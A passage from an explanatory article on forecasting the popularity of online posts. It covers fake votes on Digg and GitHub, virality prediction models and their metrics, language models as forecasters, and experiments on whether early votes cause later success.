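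The letter gives no estimate of how many votes were fake or how much they changed the ranking. Mezzell also acknowledged that the company had not found a product that enough people wanted, so bots were not Digg's only problem. The spammers' interest in Google suggests that some cared more about placing links on Digg than about winning votes there. It is therefore unclear how much worse a popularity forecast would have performed on the new Digg than on the old one.

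Digg returned in May as a site for news about AI. At first it ranked stories by activity on X instead of asking its own readers to vote. According to Gizmodo, the system analyses both popularity and sentiment. Digg says on its "About" page that it gives more weight to many different voices than to one voice repeated. It brought back reader voting on September 22.

Ranking by activity on X moves the problem of fake votes to another site. Digg can choose which X accounts to consider, and an established account is harder to create than a new Digg account. Counting distinct accounts stops one account from having ten times the influence, but it doesn't make the accounts independent, because the people behind them read one another's posts. Ten of them discussing a story may all have heard about it from the same person.

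### What bought votes achieve

People were selling votes on Digg long before AI agents could cast them. *Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network* (2009) cites the website of Subvert and Profit, a service that paid Digg users to vote for its customers' items.

The best measurements of such a trade come from GitHub, where programmers share software and give projects they like a star. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, searched the site's records for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star or two, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same times. Most of the suspected fake stars went to short-lived projects that contained malicious software.

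Some projects seemed to have bought stars just to look popular. He, Yang and colleagues estimated that fake stars attracted more real ones for less than two months, then became a burden. This estimate comes from comparing projects over time, not from an experiment, and projects that buy stars may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Still, it suggests that a bought vote is a much weaker sign of future growth than a real one.

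Bought votes can therefore inflate a forecast. Suppose an item has 100 votes one hour after promotion, and its submitter bought 50 of them. Szabo and Huberman's multiplier for Digg, 5.92, gives a forecast of 592. If the bought votes attract no others, the 50 real votes grow to about 296, and the item finishes with about 346.

On a site that promotes posts once they reach a set number of votes, when someone buys votes matters more than how many they buy. In 2006, ten bought votes could have taken a Digg item from 30 votes to 40 and onto the front page, where hundreds of strangers might have voted for it. The same ten votes would have made almost no difference to an item already on the front page.

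### Checking whether voters are independent

A site can look for links between voters, as Digg began to do in 2006. This catches friends who vote for everything their group submits, if they follow one another on the site. It misses friends who organise their votes by email or private chat instead, and most bought votes, since a seller has no reason to make the accounts follow the customer.

Such votes look like votes from strangers, which predict a high final count. In the earlier example of items A and B, item B had eight votes from strangers and a forecast of 815 more votes. If six of the eight were bought, strangers' real interest would be 0.02 instead of 0.08, and the item would gain only about 215. Fake strangers can therefore mislead a forecaster who separates followers from strangers more than one who counts all votes equally, and anyone who knows that a site rewards votes from unconnected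 users can supply such votes.

A stricter check accepts votes only from users whom others trust. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes one designed to resist "Sybil" attacks, in which one person controls many accounts. The system passes votes along the links between users and limits how many votes each link can carry. If an attacker creates 1,000 accounts but real users have linked to only five of them, only about five of the attacker's votes get through.

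Using follower links to decide which votes to trust works against newly created accounts, but not against a service like Subvert and Profit, which used real people with real connections. It can also discard honest votes. In the June 2009 data, 78,007 of Digg's 139,409 voters had no followers. This method would have had no basis for trusting any of them, although many were probably ordinary readers and their votes were especially useful for forecasting.

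Looking for accounts that repeatedly act together, as He, Yang and colleagues did, requires no data on links between users. It works well when a seller uses the same accounts for many customers. But it needs a history of past votes, so it helps little in judging an item's first ten votes if they come from new accounts. A seller can also make the pattern harder to find by using different accounts for each job and having them vote for other items in between. Profiles are a poor guide, because the suspected GitHub accounts had profiles much like those of ordinary users.

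The same method can wrongly flag real people. Regular readers of a small forum often vote for the same items soon after they appear, and a link in a newsletter can bring many readers to an item within minutes. Their votes are genuine but may be poor evidence of what a wider audience will like.

Proving that each account belongs to a different person would stop one operator from casting hundreds of votes, but people could still sell their votes or vote for a friend's item without reading it. Even with a perfect check, a site would have to distinguish followers from strangers.

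Bans also make it harder to learn from past posts. If a site deletes fake accounts after a few days and removes their votes, its historical records will contain mostly genuine votes, but the counts available when a forecast is made will still include the fake ones. A forecaster can avoid this mismatch by saving early votes as they arrive. Comparing the saved counts with the later, cleaned ones also shows how many early votes the site usually removes, and for which kinds of posts.

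## Adding content, author and community data

On Digg, links among an item's first voters helped predict its final vote count, but the direction of this relationship varies by site. Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, tested similar measures on songs from Last.fm, photos from Flickr, books from Goodreads and links from Twitter. Items whose early voters had more connections with one another became slightly more popular on Flickr and slightly less popular on Last.fm. Of the 25 measures they tested, 12 were associated with higher popularity on some sites and lower popularity on others.

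The speed of early votes was a far more consistent predictor. Shulman and colleagues took items with at least five votes and predicted whether each would finish above the median, so random guessing would be right half the time. Using all their data, they were right for 73% of items on Goodreads and up to 83% on Twitter. Using only the time an item took to get its fifth vote, they reached about 97% of that accuracy. A model trained on timings from one site lost less than five percentage points of accuracy on another.

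Shulman and colleagues then compared only items that had exactly five votes after the same number of days. Accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites with enough data. They concluded that forecasters could predict popularity fairly well while understanding little about it, because forecasters had mostly found that items that gain votes quickly at first tend to end up popular. Researchers have since added much more data about posts, authors and communities.

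### Precision-recall area and ROC area

Accuracy is a useful measure when half the items count as popular, but it misleads when few do. Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2026), in *From Veracity to Diffusion*, trained a network on the text of news articles, about one in 20 of which went viral. It classified about 95% of the articles correctly but found only 0.3% of the viral ones, because it labelled almost everything "not viral".

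Two other measures show this failure. *Precision* is the share of a forecaster's picks that turn out viral, and *recall* is the share of all viral posts that the forecaster picked. Both depend on where the forecaster sets the cut-off. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 118,331 Reddit posts between 0 and 1. Of these, 11,459 were viral, meaning they were in roughly the top tenth of their community. The table shows precision and recall at two cut-offs.

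| Cut-off | Posts picked | Viral posts among them | Precision | Recall | Share of ordinary posts wrongly picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 434 | 307 | 71% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.31 | 19,044 | 6,079 | 32% | 53% | 12% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off in one number. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the base rate, 0.097 here, for a random one. The network of Somvanshi and colleagues reached 0.358.

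The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the share of ordinary posts wrongly picked as viral. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen viral post has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scores give an area of 0.5, however rare viral posts are, and this network reached 0.836.

When viral posts are rare, ROC area can be high even if most picks are wrong. Ordinary posts outnumber viral ones by nine to one, so wrongly picking 12% of the ordinary posts makes two-thirds of all picks wrong. Precision matters more to anyone who has to read through the picks.

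### Reddit memes from 30 minutes to seven hours

*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* followed 46,578 posts in 25 communities from March to May 2025. It trained its models on posts up to May 15 and tested them on the 9,316 posts from the rest of the month. Its best model used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

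The model used three broad kinds of data:

- *Temporal* data covered the time of posting and the pace of votes, including speed (votes gained per minute) and acceleration (the change in speed).
- *Network* data covered the author's karma, which is Reddit's running total of votes for a user's contributions, the size of the community, and the post's movement between Reddit's lists.
- *Content* data covered the image, the text, and labels for things such as topic, meme template and intended audience. Google's language model Gemini supplied these labels.

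The speed and acceleration of voting can distinguish posts with equal vote counts. Suppose one post has 5, 15 and 35 votes after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and another has 20, 30 and 35. Extrapolating from the count at 30 minutes gives both the same prediction, but over the last ten minutes the first post gained two votes a minute and was speeding up, while the second gained one every two minutes and was slowing down.

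The researchers classed 4.73% of the training posts as viral, so random scoring would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.05. With 30 minutes of data, the model's area was about nine times as large.

| Time since posting | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 2 hours | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 4 hours | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 7 hours | 0.80 | 0.98 |

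The ROC area was already near its maximum at 30 minutes, but the precision-recall area nearly doubled by the seventh hour.

To see what each kind of data contributed, the researchers also trained models on parts of the data from the first two hours.

| Data used at two hours | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Text only | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| All content data | 0.13 | 0.67 |
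| Network only | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Content and network | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Temporal only | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Everything | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Network data were slightly better than temporal data (the pace of votes) at separating viral from ordinary posts across the whole ranking, as measured by ROC area. Temporal data had a much higher precision-recall area, meaning they put more viral posts near the top, so they are more useful for making a short list of likely successes.

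How much a data source improves the forecast also depends on what data the forecaster already has. Adding temporal data to all the other data raised the area by 0.22, while adding the other data to temporal data raised it by 0.11.

As posts aged, the predictions depended more on temporal data and less on network data. In a SHAP analysis, which divides each prediction among the inputs that produced it, network data accounted for about 60% of the total at 30 minutes and temporal data for 18%. The two were about equal after three hours, at close to 40% each. By the seventh hour, temporal data had risen to 58% and network data had fallen to 28%. This makes sense because a forecaster with only a few votes has to rely on how the author and the community usually do. As votes accumulate, the forecaster can rely more on the post's own record.

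Part of the early strength of network data probably comes from how the study defined "viral". It divided votes, comments and crossposts by the community's number of subscribers before combining them into a final score. A post's 500 votes therefore count as 1,000 per 100,000 subscribers in a community of 50,000, but only 10 per 100,000 in a community of five million. The model's inputs included each community's size, so it could rule out many posts from large communities before anyone had voted. Posts from small communities did go viral much more often. If the score had used raw votes, posts from large communities might have gone viral more often.

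The network data also included how long a post had spent in Reddit's "New" list and whether it had moved to "Hot". Moving to "Hot" gives a post a larger audience, much like promotion on Digg. A model that uses this information partly relies on Reddit's own decision about what to show, so the 0.35 for network data overstates what an author's record and choice of community can predict alone.

### Why content alone predicts so little

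The meme researchers describe a "content ceiling" at an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.13. Larger neural networks working directly on the images and text did no better than Gemini's labels, including BERT, which used text and reached 0.13, and CLIP, which used images and text and reached 0.10.

Better content analysis can't remove this limit completely. A content-only model has to give two copies of the same picture the same score, and Eric Gilbert's study of r/pics found that about half of the links that became popular there had failed when first posted. But the 0.13 figure is for memes, where a joke can depend on last week's jokes, and the popularity of other material may be easier to predict.

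With news articles, it is also easier to classify a text than to predict its popularity. In the collection where a network using text alone almost never identified a viral article, its cut-off was useless, but it still ranked articles fairly well, with a ROC area of 0.828. Adding the average engagement of each article's outlet raised the area to 0.868, and the best combination reached 0.881. On the same collection, Savatteri and colleagues used text alone to tell fake news from real with a ROC area of 0.999.

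Text mattered more in longer discussions. When Sahu and colleagues removed it from their model of two Reddit forums, the error in predicting upvotes rose by 16.5%. Removing the timing of replies raised the error in predicting a discussion's size by 18.7%. Images mattered least. The text data included early comments as well as the opening post, so some of the benefit came from readers' reactions.

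Early replies also improved forecasts of later replies more than forecasts of votes. In r/Gaming, the model's forecasts of a discussion's size were typically off by a factor of 3.9 when it used only the opening post, and 2.2 after 90 minutes. For upvotes, the factor fell only from 9.5 to 7.5. The model had no early vote counts, which would probably have helped more than anything else.

Data from other communities can partly make up for this. Training a single network on three Reddit forums and Bluesky reduced the 90-minute error for r/Gaming upvotes to a factor of 2.8, but made forecasts of Bluesky likes slightly worse. The r/Gaming gain is large enough to call for some caution, because it could also arise if versions of the same discussion, cut off at different times, appeared in both the training and test data.

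### Trends outside the site

The same post about an earthquake may do well this week and badly next month. Somvanshi and colleagues tried to capture this with Wikipedia data, assuming that a sudden rise in an article's readers shows what interests the public. They counted an article as trending if its daily views had at least doubled and exceeded 3,000. For each Reddit post, they took the titles of the 512 strongest trending articles from the previous seven days, and the network learned to give more weight to titles close in meaning to the post.

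The data covered 788,873 posts from ten communities between 2021 and 2023 and included no early votes. A model using each post's text, community and posting time had a precision-recall area of 0.343. Adding the year raised this to 0.355, and adding the Wikipedia trends raised it to 0.358. The last gain is so small that the two models' margins of error overlap.

Even these gains may not be available to a forecaster. The year mattered because typical engagement changed between 2021 and 2023, but nobody can know a new year's typical engagement before it starts. Somvanshi and colleagues also split posts randomly between training and testing, so the network trained on posts from the same weeks as those it was tested on. They chose this split to study whether posts match current interests, and do not claim to forecast later posts.

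The full model did best in r/technology, with an area of 0.449, and worst in r/gaming, with 0.238. It tended to miss posts that succeeded through outrage or a community's own humour, which a list of trending encyclopedia articles is unlikely to reveal.

### Early likes for true and false news

More early data usually helps, but Savatteri and colleagues found an exception. For each news story in a collection, they added up the likes on the first one, three, five or ten tweets that spread it. They then tested how well this sum predicted whether the likes on all of the story's tweets would pass a threshold. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve, with separate thresholds for true and false stories.

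| Stories and threshold | First tweet | First ten tweets |
|---|---|---|
| True, above the median | 0.578 | 0.727 |
| True, top 5% | 0.685 | 0.907 |
| False, above the median | 0.574 | 0.665 |
| False, top 5% | 0.661 | 0.537 |

For false stories, nine more tweets helped less at the median, and the forecast of the top 5% was little better than chance even with them. These results are not enough to conclude that false news spreads less predictably, because the top 5% is a small group and a few unusual stories could change its result considerably.

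The threshold for the top 5% was also much higher for true stories, at about 59,000 likes, than for false ones, at about 2,800. A story with 59,000 likes may have gotten most of them from one very popular tweet, and the forecast is easy if that tweet is among the first ten.

The like counts also appear to be totals from when the tweets were collected, which could be long after the tenth tweet. Someone forecasting live would see only the likes received by the tenth tweet, so all eight figures may be too favourable.

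### Does OmniTrend isolate exposure?

In OmniTrend, whose forecast adds an attractiveness score to an exposure score on a logarithmic scale, Ye and colleagues train the attractiveness network first, on observed popularity. They then freeze it and train a second model to predict what it missed:

**exposure target = log(1 + engagement) − estimated attractiveness**

OmniTrend calculates exposure without view counts. If the first network expects about 200 votes from a post's content and the post gets 1,000, the exposure model is trained to predict about five times the usual exposure for that post. That is correct if five times as many people saw it, but the target would be the same if the usual number of people saw it and liked it five times as much, perhaps because of a joke the network failed to detect. "Exposure" in OmniTrend therefore means the part of popularity that the content score doesn't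 explain and the exposure model can predict.

The attractiveness score can also reflect visibility, because its text input includes the author's biography and location, which may reveal that the author is famous. The exposure model can likewise reflect appeal, because it uses the popularity of the ten earlier posts most similar in content. If pictures of kittens always do well, for example, their appeal is counted as exposure.

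The two scores are almost statistically independent, which is a reason to doubt that they measure appeal and visibility, though Ye and colleagues offer it as evidence that they do. Appeal and visibility should be related on most sites, since ranking systems show people more of what others have liked. Training one model on what another failed to predict also tends to produce unrelated scores, whatever those scores measure.

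The split is still useful for forecasting. On a collection of 486,000 images, the content score alone had a rank correlation of 0.52 with popularity, the exposure score alone had 0.65, and both together had 0.71. A direct test of the split would need posts with known view counts, where the exposure score should predict views and the content score should predict votes per view.

### Language models as forecasters

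A language model can read a post and its early replies and forecast a number without training on past posts, which researchers call zero-shot prediction. Sahu and colleagues compared this with showing the model four similar discussions and their outcomes, and with training it further on past discussions. The table gives their results for the size of r/Futurology discussions, converted into the factor by which a forecast was typically wrong.

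| Method | Opening post only | After three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 21 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, four examples | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, further training | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 18 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, four examples | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Sahu and colleagues' own network | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The specialised network performed best on every measure of popularity tested. Somvanshi and colleagues cite Reddit-V, a 2025 benchmark of 25,000 Reddit posts, on which trained models also outperformed zero-shot prediction.

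Much of the zero-shot error seems to come from a lack of information about the scale. Given only the opening post, Qwen3-VL-8B and a third model, Gemma 3 12B, had the same error to three decimal places. They probably gave the same answer for nearly every post, perhaps zero replies. Four examples mostly corrected this. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

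Even with the right scale, a model may rank posts differently from voters. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of scale by comparing answers to the same question on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Each question had four answers, from the least to the most popular. The study asked language models to judge the answers and measured how well the judgements matched the order by votes.

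The best judge, a Claude model, had an average rank correlation of 0.18 with the votes. DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama models were all slightly below zero. The judges chose the most popular answer 8% to 16% of the time, while a random choice would be right 25% of the time. Ties explain some of this shortfall. The median correlation for two judges was 0.258, which is impossible with four answers unless some share a score.

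Zhang and colleagues also asked models to write answers for each level of popularity. As the target popularity rose, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with more votes tended to have stronger emotion, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95), but had a correlation of −0.07 on real answers.

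Despite these results, the models could still be good at judging which of two answers a reader would prefer when shown both side by side. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in the question's audience, but an early answer or one by a well-known author can still get more views, and so more votes. When 100 people compared AI-written answers with real ones, they preferred the AI-written answer about 60% of the time.

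Language models have done better when they supply data to another program than when they make the prediction themselves. The best predictor in Zhang and colleagues' test used a DeepSeek model to score each answer's logic, emotion and expression, then used real votes to set the weight of each score. It reached a correlation of 0.36 and picked the most popular answer 44% of the time. When a DeepSeek model judged the answers directly, the correlation was −0.08.

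*Forecasting the Buzz* reports a similar result for Weibo hashtags. Giving a conventional predictor written reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini about the topic, the likely audience and the time of posting raised its rank correlation from 0.300 to 0.387. Adding only the reasoning about the topic raised it to 0.374. However, the typical error fell by only about 3%, and reasoning from a weaker model, Llama3-8B, helped little.

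### Choosing a method

Before a post has any votes, the best starting point is usually how the author's earlier posts did in the same community. A language model can add labels for topic and audience, and the forecaster can learn from past posts how much weight to give them. Asking the language model directly for a vote count is a poor substitute, but showing it a few similar posts with their final counts will make its answer more realistic. Forecasts at this stage can help decide which posts to look at first, but they are too uncertain for setting an advertising price.

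Once a post has ten votes, the most useful new fact is how long they took to arrive, preferably measured on the activity clock. If the site shows who voted, the forecaster can also separate followers' votes from strangers' votes, as Lerman and Hogg did on Digg. Given the results on Flickr and Last.fm, the effect of such connections should be estimated again for each site. The author's record still matters, because luck plays a large part in so few votes.

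Whether an hour of data is enough depends on how long posts on the site stay active. On Digg, a simple multiplier worked well an hour after promotion, so it is a good starting point for forecasters with similar data. For Reddit memes, an hour of data gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.54, and it is worth the effort to combine speed, acceleration, author and community in a model such as XGBoost. Comparing this model with one that uses only the vote count and its timing would show whether the extra data help. Any that don't improve the result can be dropped, probably starting with images.

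A site's operator can use its full logs to see how many views each post has had. The operator can then estimate what share of followers and what share of strangers vote for a post when they see it, and multiply each share by the views the site plans to give that group to predict the post's votes. On a personalised feed, the first viewers are often those most likely to enjoy a post, so the operator can first show it to a small random group instead, although this wastes some views. If 20 out of 400 randomly chosen users vote for a post, the share of all users who would vote for it is probably between 3% and 8%.

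## Whether early votes cause later popularity

An operator who shows a post to a random group of users treats their votes as a measure of how much people like it. But those votes may also make the post more popular, because they raise the vote count that later users see and improve the post's position. Ten fake early votes should attract more votes only if early votes have this effect.

### Why voting records can't settle the question

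Items with many early votes tend to end up popular, whether those votes cause the popularity or only reflect the items' quality. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) uses a classic model, the Pólya urn, to show how hard these two explanations are to tell apart. The urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each new ball can stand for a vote, black for item A and red for item B. Voters are then more likely to choose whichever item is ahead, although neither is better.

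In a second model, one item really is better. A single probability *p* is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and each voter chooses A with that probability. Earlier votes have no effect on later ones.

Any given sequence of votes is equally likely under both models. For two votes for A followed by one for B, the urn gives a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. In the second model, the probability is the average of *p*² × (1 − *p*) over all values of *p*, which is also 1/12. No statistical test of the votes alone can identify which model produced them. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that for every model based on hidden differences, there is a model based on reinforcement that generates identical data.

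To test whether early votes cause later popularity, researchers need to change an item's early votes without changing the item. The experiments below do this by assigning early success at random or by restarting the same items with different voters.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran Music Lab, the song-download experiment that Stoddard used to check his estimates of quality, and reported it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so each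 song had eight chances to become popular.

If downloads depended only on a song's appeal, the song should have ended with about the same share of downloads in every world. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share between every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. The averages were larger than those between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group. The songs that did best without counts never did very badly with them, and the worst never did extremely well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

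Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so earlier downloads could influence people only through the displayed number. That number alone was enough to influence choices. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first, and both inequality and unpredictability were greater. Sorting the songs by popularity seems to have made the influence stronger, but the layout also changed from a grid to a single column, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much ranking added.

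*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) also found that visible counts increase inequality. The experiment had 1,008 participants and 128 separate markets for small black-and-white images. Each participant saw up to 12 recent images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the new version to the market. In half the markets, participants could see how often others had picked each image. The Gini coefficient was 0.69 in these markets and 0.61 in the others, where 0 means all images are equally successful and values close to 1 mean a few take everything. The starting image also had a longer-lasting effect in markets with counts.

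Gautheron and colleagues estimated that choices based on the counts mainly replaced random choices. People chose images on merit about as often in both kinds of market. This suggests that displayed counts matter most to people without a strong preference. But participants were trying to make images that others would pick, so they had a reason to follow popularity that ordinary voters don't have. Gautheron and colleagues also cite earlier studies of Twitter that found no evidence of this kind of popularity bias.

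### One random vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single vote on an unnamed news site that worked much like Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some comments an upvote or a downvote, and gave neither to a control group.

A *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013) found that an early upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. This is an example of herding, in which people follow the choices of those before them. An early downvote had no clear effect on the final rating. The paper attributes this to two reactions that cancelled out, as some users joined in while others corrected the downvote.

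The site listed comments by recency, so a vote could not move a comment up the page. The effect must have come through the displayed rating. Part of the effect was extra attention, since comments with a random vote drew more voters. But Taylor reports that the share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so the random vote seems to have changed some people's opinions too.

On Reddit, a vote changes a post's position as well as its displayed score. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) first reported an experiment there by Weninger, Glenski and colleagues. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, a program selected the newest post on the site and, after a random delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote with equal probability. Four days later the program recorded the post's final score, and the researchers removed their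 own vote from it.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports results from a similar experiment on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

| Random vote | Change in average final score |
|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.0% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.2% |
| Upvote on a comment | No significant increase |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% |

Posts with a random upvote were also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Few posts score that high, so this figure is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so a handful of very popular posts can distort the averages. However, tests that compared the order of the scores instead also found that upvotes helped posts and downvotes hurt them.

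The comment results are less reliable. With equal odds of assignment, each of the three groups should have contained about 32,200 comments, give or take a few hundred. The upvoted group had 35,704 and the control group 28,952. Comments probably dropped out of the groups at different rates, so those that remained may not have been comparable across groups.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to ranking. An upvote moves a post up, so more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. This is plausible, especially since Chan and colleagues later found that rising in r/popular brought a post more comments. But the random vote changed score and position together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A site could separate the two effects by adding the extra vote only to the displayed score for some posts, only to the ranking calculation for others,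 and to both for a third group.

A random upvote raised the average score by only 11%, which is small compared with what a forecaster might infer from a real vote. If one post has two votes and another of the same age has one, direct extrapolation predicts that the first will finish with twice as many votes. If it does, most of its advantage probably comes from its appeal or its audience rather than from the extra vote itself.

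### Random donations, awards and signatures

Early success can have much larger effects elsewhere. In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues reported experiments on four websites. They gave early successes to randomly chosen projects, reviews, editors and petitions, then counted later successes from other people. The Kickstarter percentages below come from *success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014), which quotes the study, and the others come from a summary by the State University of New York.

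| Website | Sample | Random early success | Later success without it | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 200 unfunded projects | A donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | 305 unrated product reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 highly active editors | An award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 52% | 66% |

Later success here means at least one more donation, "very helpful" rating, award or signature. The researchers had themselves judged all the Epinions reviews very helpful, and the Wikipedia editors were among the most productive 1%. Those two results therefore show how recognition affects good work, but not whether it can make poor work successful.

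Further initial support added less than the first donation did. In another Kickstarter test, 32% of projects with no initial donation attracted money from others, compared with 74% of those with one initial donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one and four donors was not statistically significant. The study concluded that early luck alone may not be enough to produce the most extreme inequality.

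The Change.org result was also uncertain. Petitions with the 12 extra signatures went on to gain 2.32 signatures on average, while the others gained 1.74, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) therefore repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality in the United States. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers. Even 59 was too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the extra signatures could influence later signers only by raising the displayed count.

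Some people signed many of the petitions, and one signed 321. Without these repeat signers, petitions that started with five signatures gained an average of 0.47 further signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was statistically significant, but van de Rijt and colleagues calculated that it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one extra signature. With repeat signers included, the averages were 4.13 and 4.49, and the effect was not significant.

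This effect is weak compared with the Kickstarter result, but the petitions were unpopular, so even a large percentage increase, such as the 72% increase from 0.47 to 0.81, would have meant few signatures. On a site that also ranks petitions by signatures, the same initial advantage could attract more people and have a larger total effect.

### Harder to predict beforehand, easier afterwards

The urn shows how herding can make popularity unpredictable before voting starts but easier to predict soon afterwards. Before the first draw, item A's eventual share of the votes is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. Since the two items are identical, even perfect knowledge of them would not improve the prediction.

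Once votes arrive, however, an early lead tends to last. If A gets eight of the first ten votes, the best forecast of its eventual share is (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 75%. If the process started again, A might get only two of the first ten, and the best forecast would be 25%. After *n* votes, the early share accounts for this much of the variation in the final share:

**R² = n ÷ (n + 2)**

R² is 0 when a forecast explains none of the variation and 1 when it explains all of it. Here R² is 0 before the first vote, 0.83 after ten votes and 0.98 after 100.

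The model with a fixed *p* gives exactly the same forecasts as the urn, so someone needs to know which model is right only if they want to change the outcome rather than just predict it. Adding eight votes for A at the start would raise A's expected share of later votes from 50% to 90% in the urn, but would have no effect on later votes with a fixed *p*.

Lerman and Hogg used this persistence to argue that influence can help a forecaster. They accepted the Music Lab findings and expected similar stories submitted to Digg on another day to finish with very different vote counts. But once an item had some votes, they could model how influence would spread from there. By influence they meant the extra views each vote brought through the followers' page, not the possibility that a high count would make viewers more willing to vote.

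In Lerman and Hogg's tests on Digg, modelling these views improved the forecasts for new items, but not always enough to be useful. One test used the first ten votes on each of 39 new items from top-ranked users to predict which items would pass 505 votes. The model was right about 30 items, compared with 27 for a method based on follower votes. Only four items passed, so predicting that none would pass would have been right about 35. However, the model correctly identified three of the four items that passed, all of which that prediction would have missed.

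Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, are more pessimistic about prediction, but they consider forecasts made before anyone has responded. They call using early results "peeking" and count Lerman and Hogg's work as an example. Peeking can help a site decide what to display, but it doesn't help an author create something popular.

Martin and colleagues divide success into skill and luck. Skill covers everything about an item and its author that affects success and is fixed in advance, and luck is the rest. The best possible forecast then has:

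**R² = 1 − (average variance among items of equal skill ÷ variance among all items)**

R² is 1 if equally skilled items all finish with the same count, and 0 if their counts vary as much as counts do across all items.

Martin and colleagues tested how well they could predict retweets for 852 million tweets containing links, posted in February 2015. Information about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05, and basic information about the user gave almost 0.2. The best model reached 0.42 for all the tweets and 0.48 for those with complete data. A model using only the average number of retweets on a user's previous 200 tweets did almost as well.

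The unexplained half could reflect missing information instead of luck. To test this, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades, or chains of sharing, on a network of 7 million users. The forecaster knew who had posted each item and exactly how contagious it was, meaning the average number of further people each sharer would reach. When all items were equally contagious, R² was about 0.93 at realistic levels of sharing. When contagiousness varied by 15% between items, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the most contagious items also had the most variable outcomes.

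Small errors in judging an item also made predictions less accurate. In one set of simulations with equally contagious items, increasing the forecaster's error from 20% to 30% reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. A real forecaster would face both problems, so Martin and colleagues think the practical limit is close to what they achieved on Twitter.

That limit is not a fixed property of social media. R² depends heavily on a few very large cascades, so a forecast with a low R² might still rank most items well. The simulation also left out limited attention and many features of real networks. It is weak evidence about forecasts made after the first votes, when the forecaster can already see how some of the luck turned out.

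Lerman and Hogg's forecasts are therefore compatible with Martin and colleagues' limit. It is harder to tell what the early votes show about an item. Lerman and Hogg used them to estimate its quality. If a lucky start brings in more votes, the predicted final count may be accurate even though the estimate of quality is too high.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A site can make a forecast come true by acting on it. Suppose two items would each get a vote from 10% of the users who see them. A model predicts 1,000 votes for one and 50 for the other, so the site promotes the first. On the front page, 10,000 people see it and 1,000 vote for it. Only 500 people see the other item, which gets 50 votes. Both forecasts are right, but they would have been just as accurate if the model had swapped them. If the site then trains its next model on these results, that model will learn to favour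 items like the first.

*Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) describes a similar cycle of visibility and popularity in systems that recommend media, products and scientific papers.

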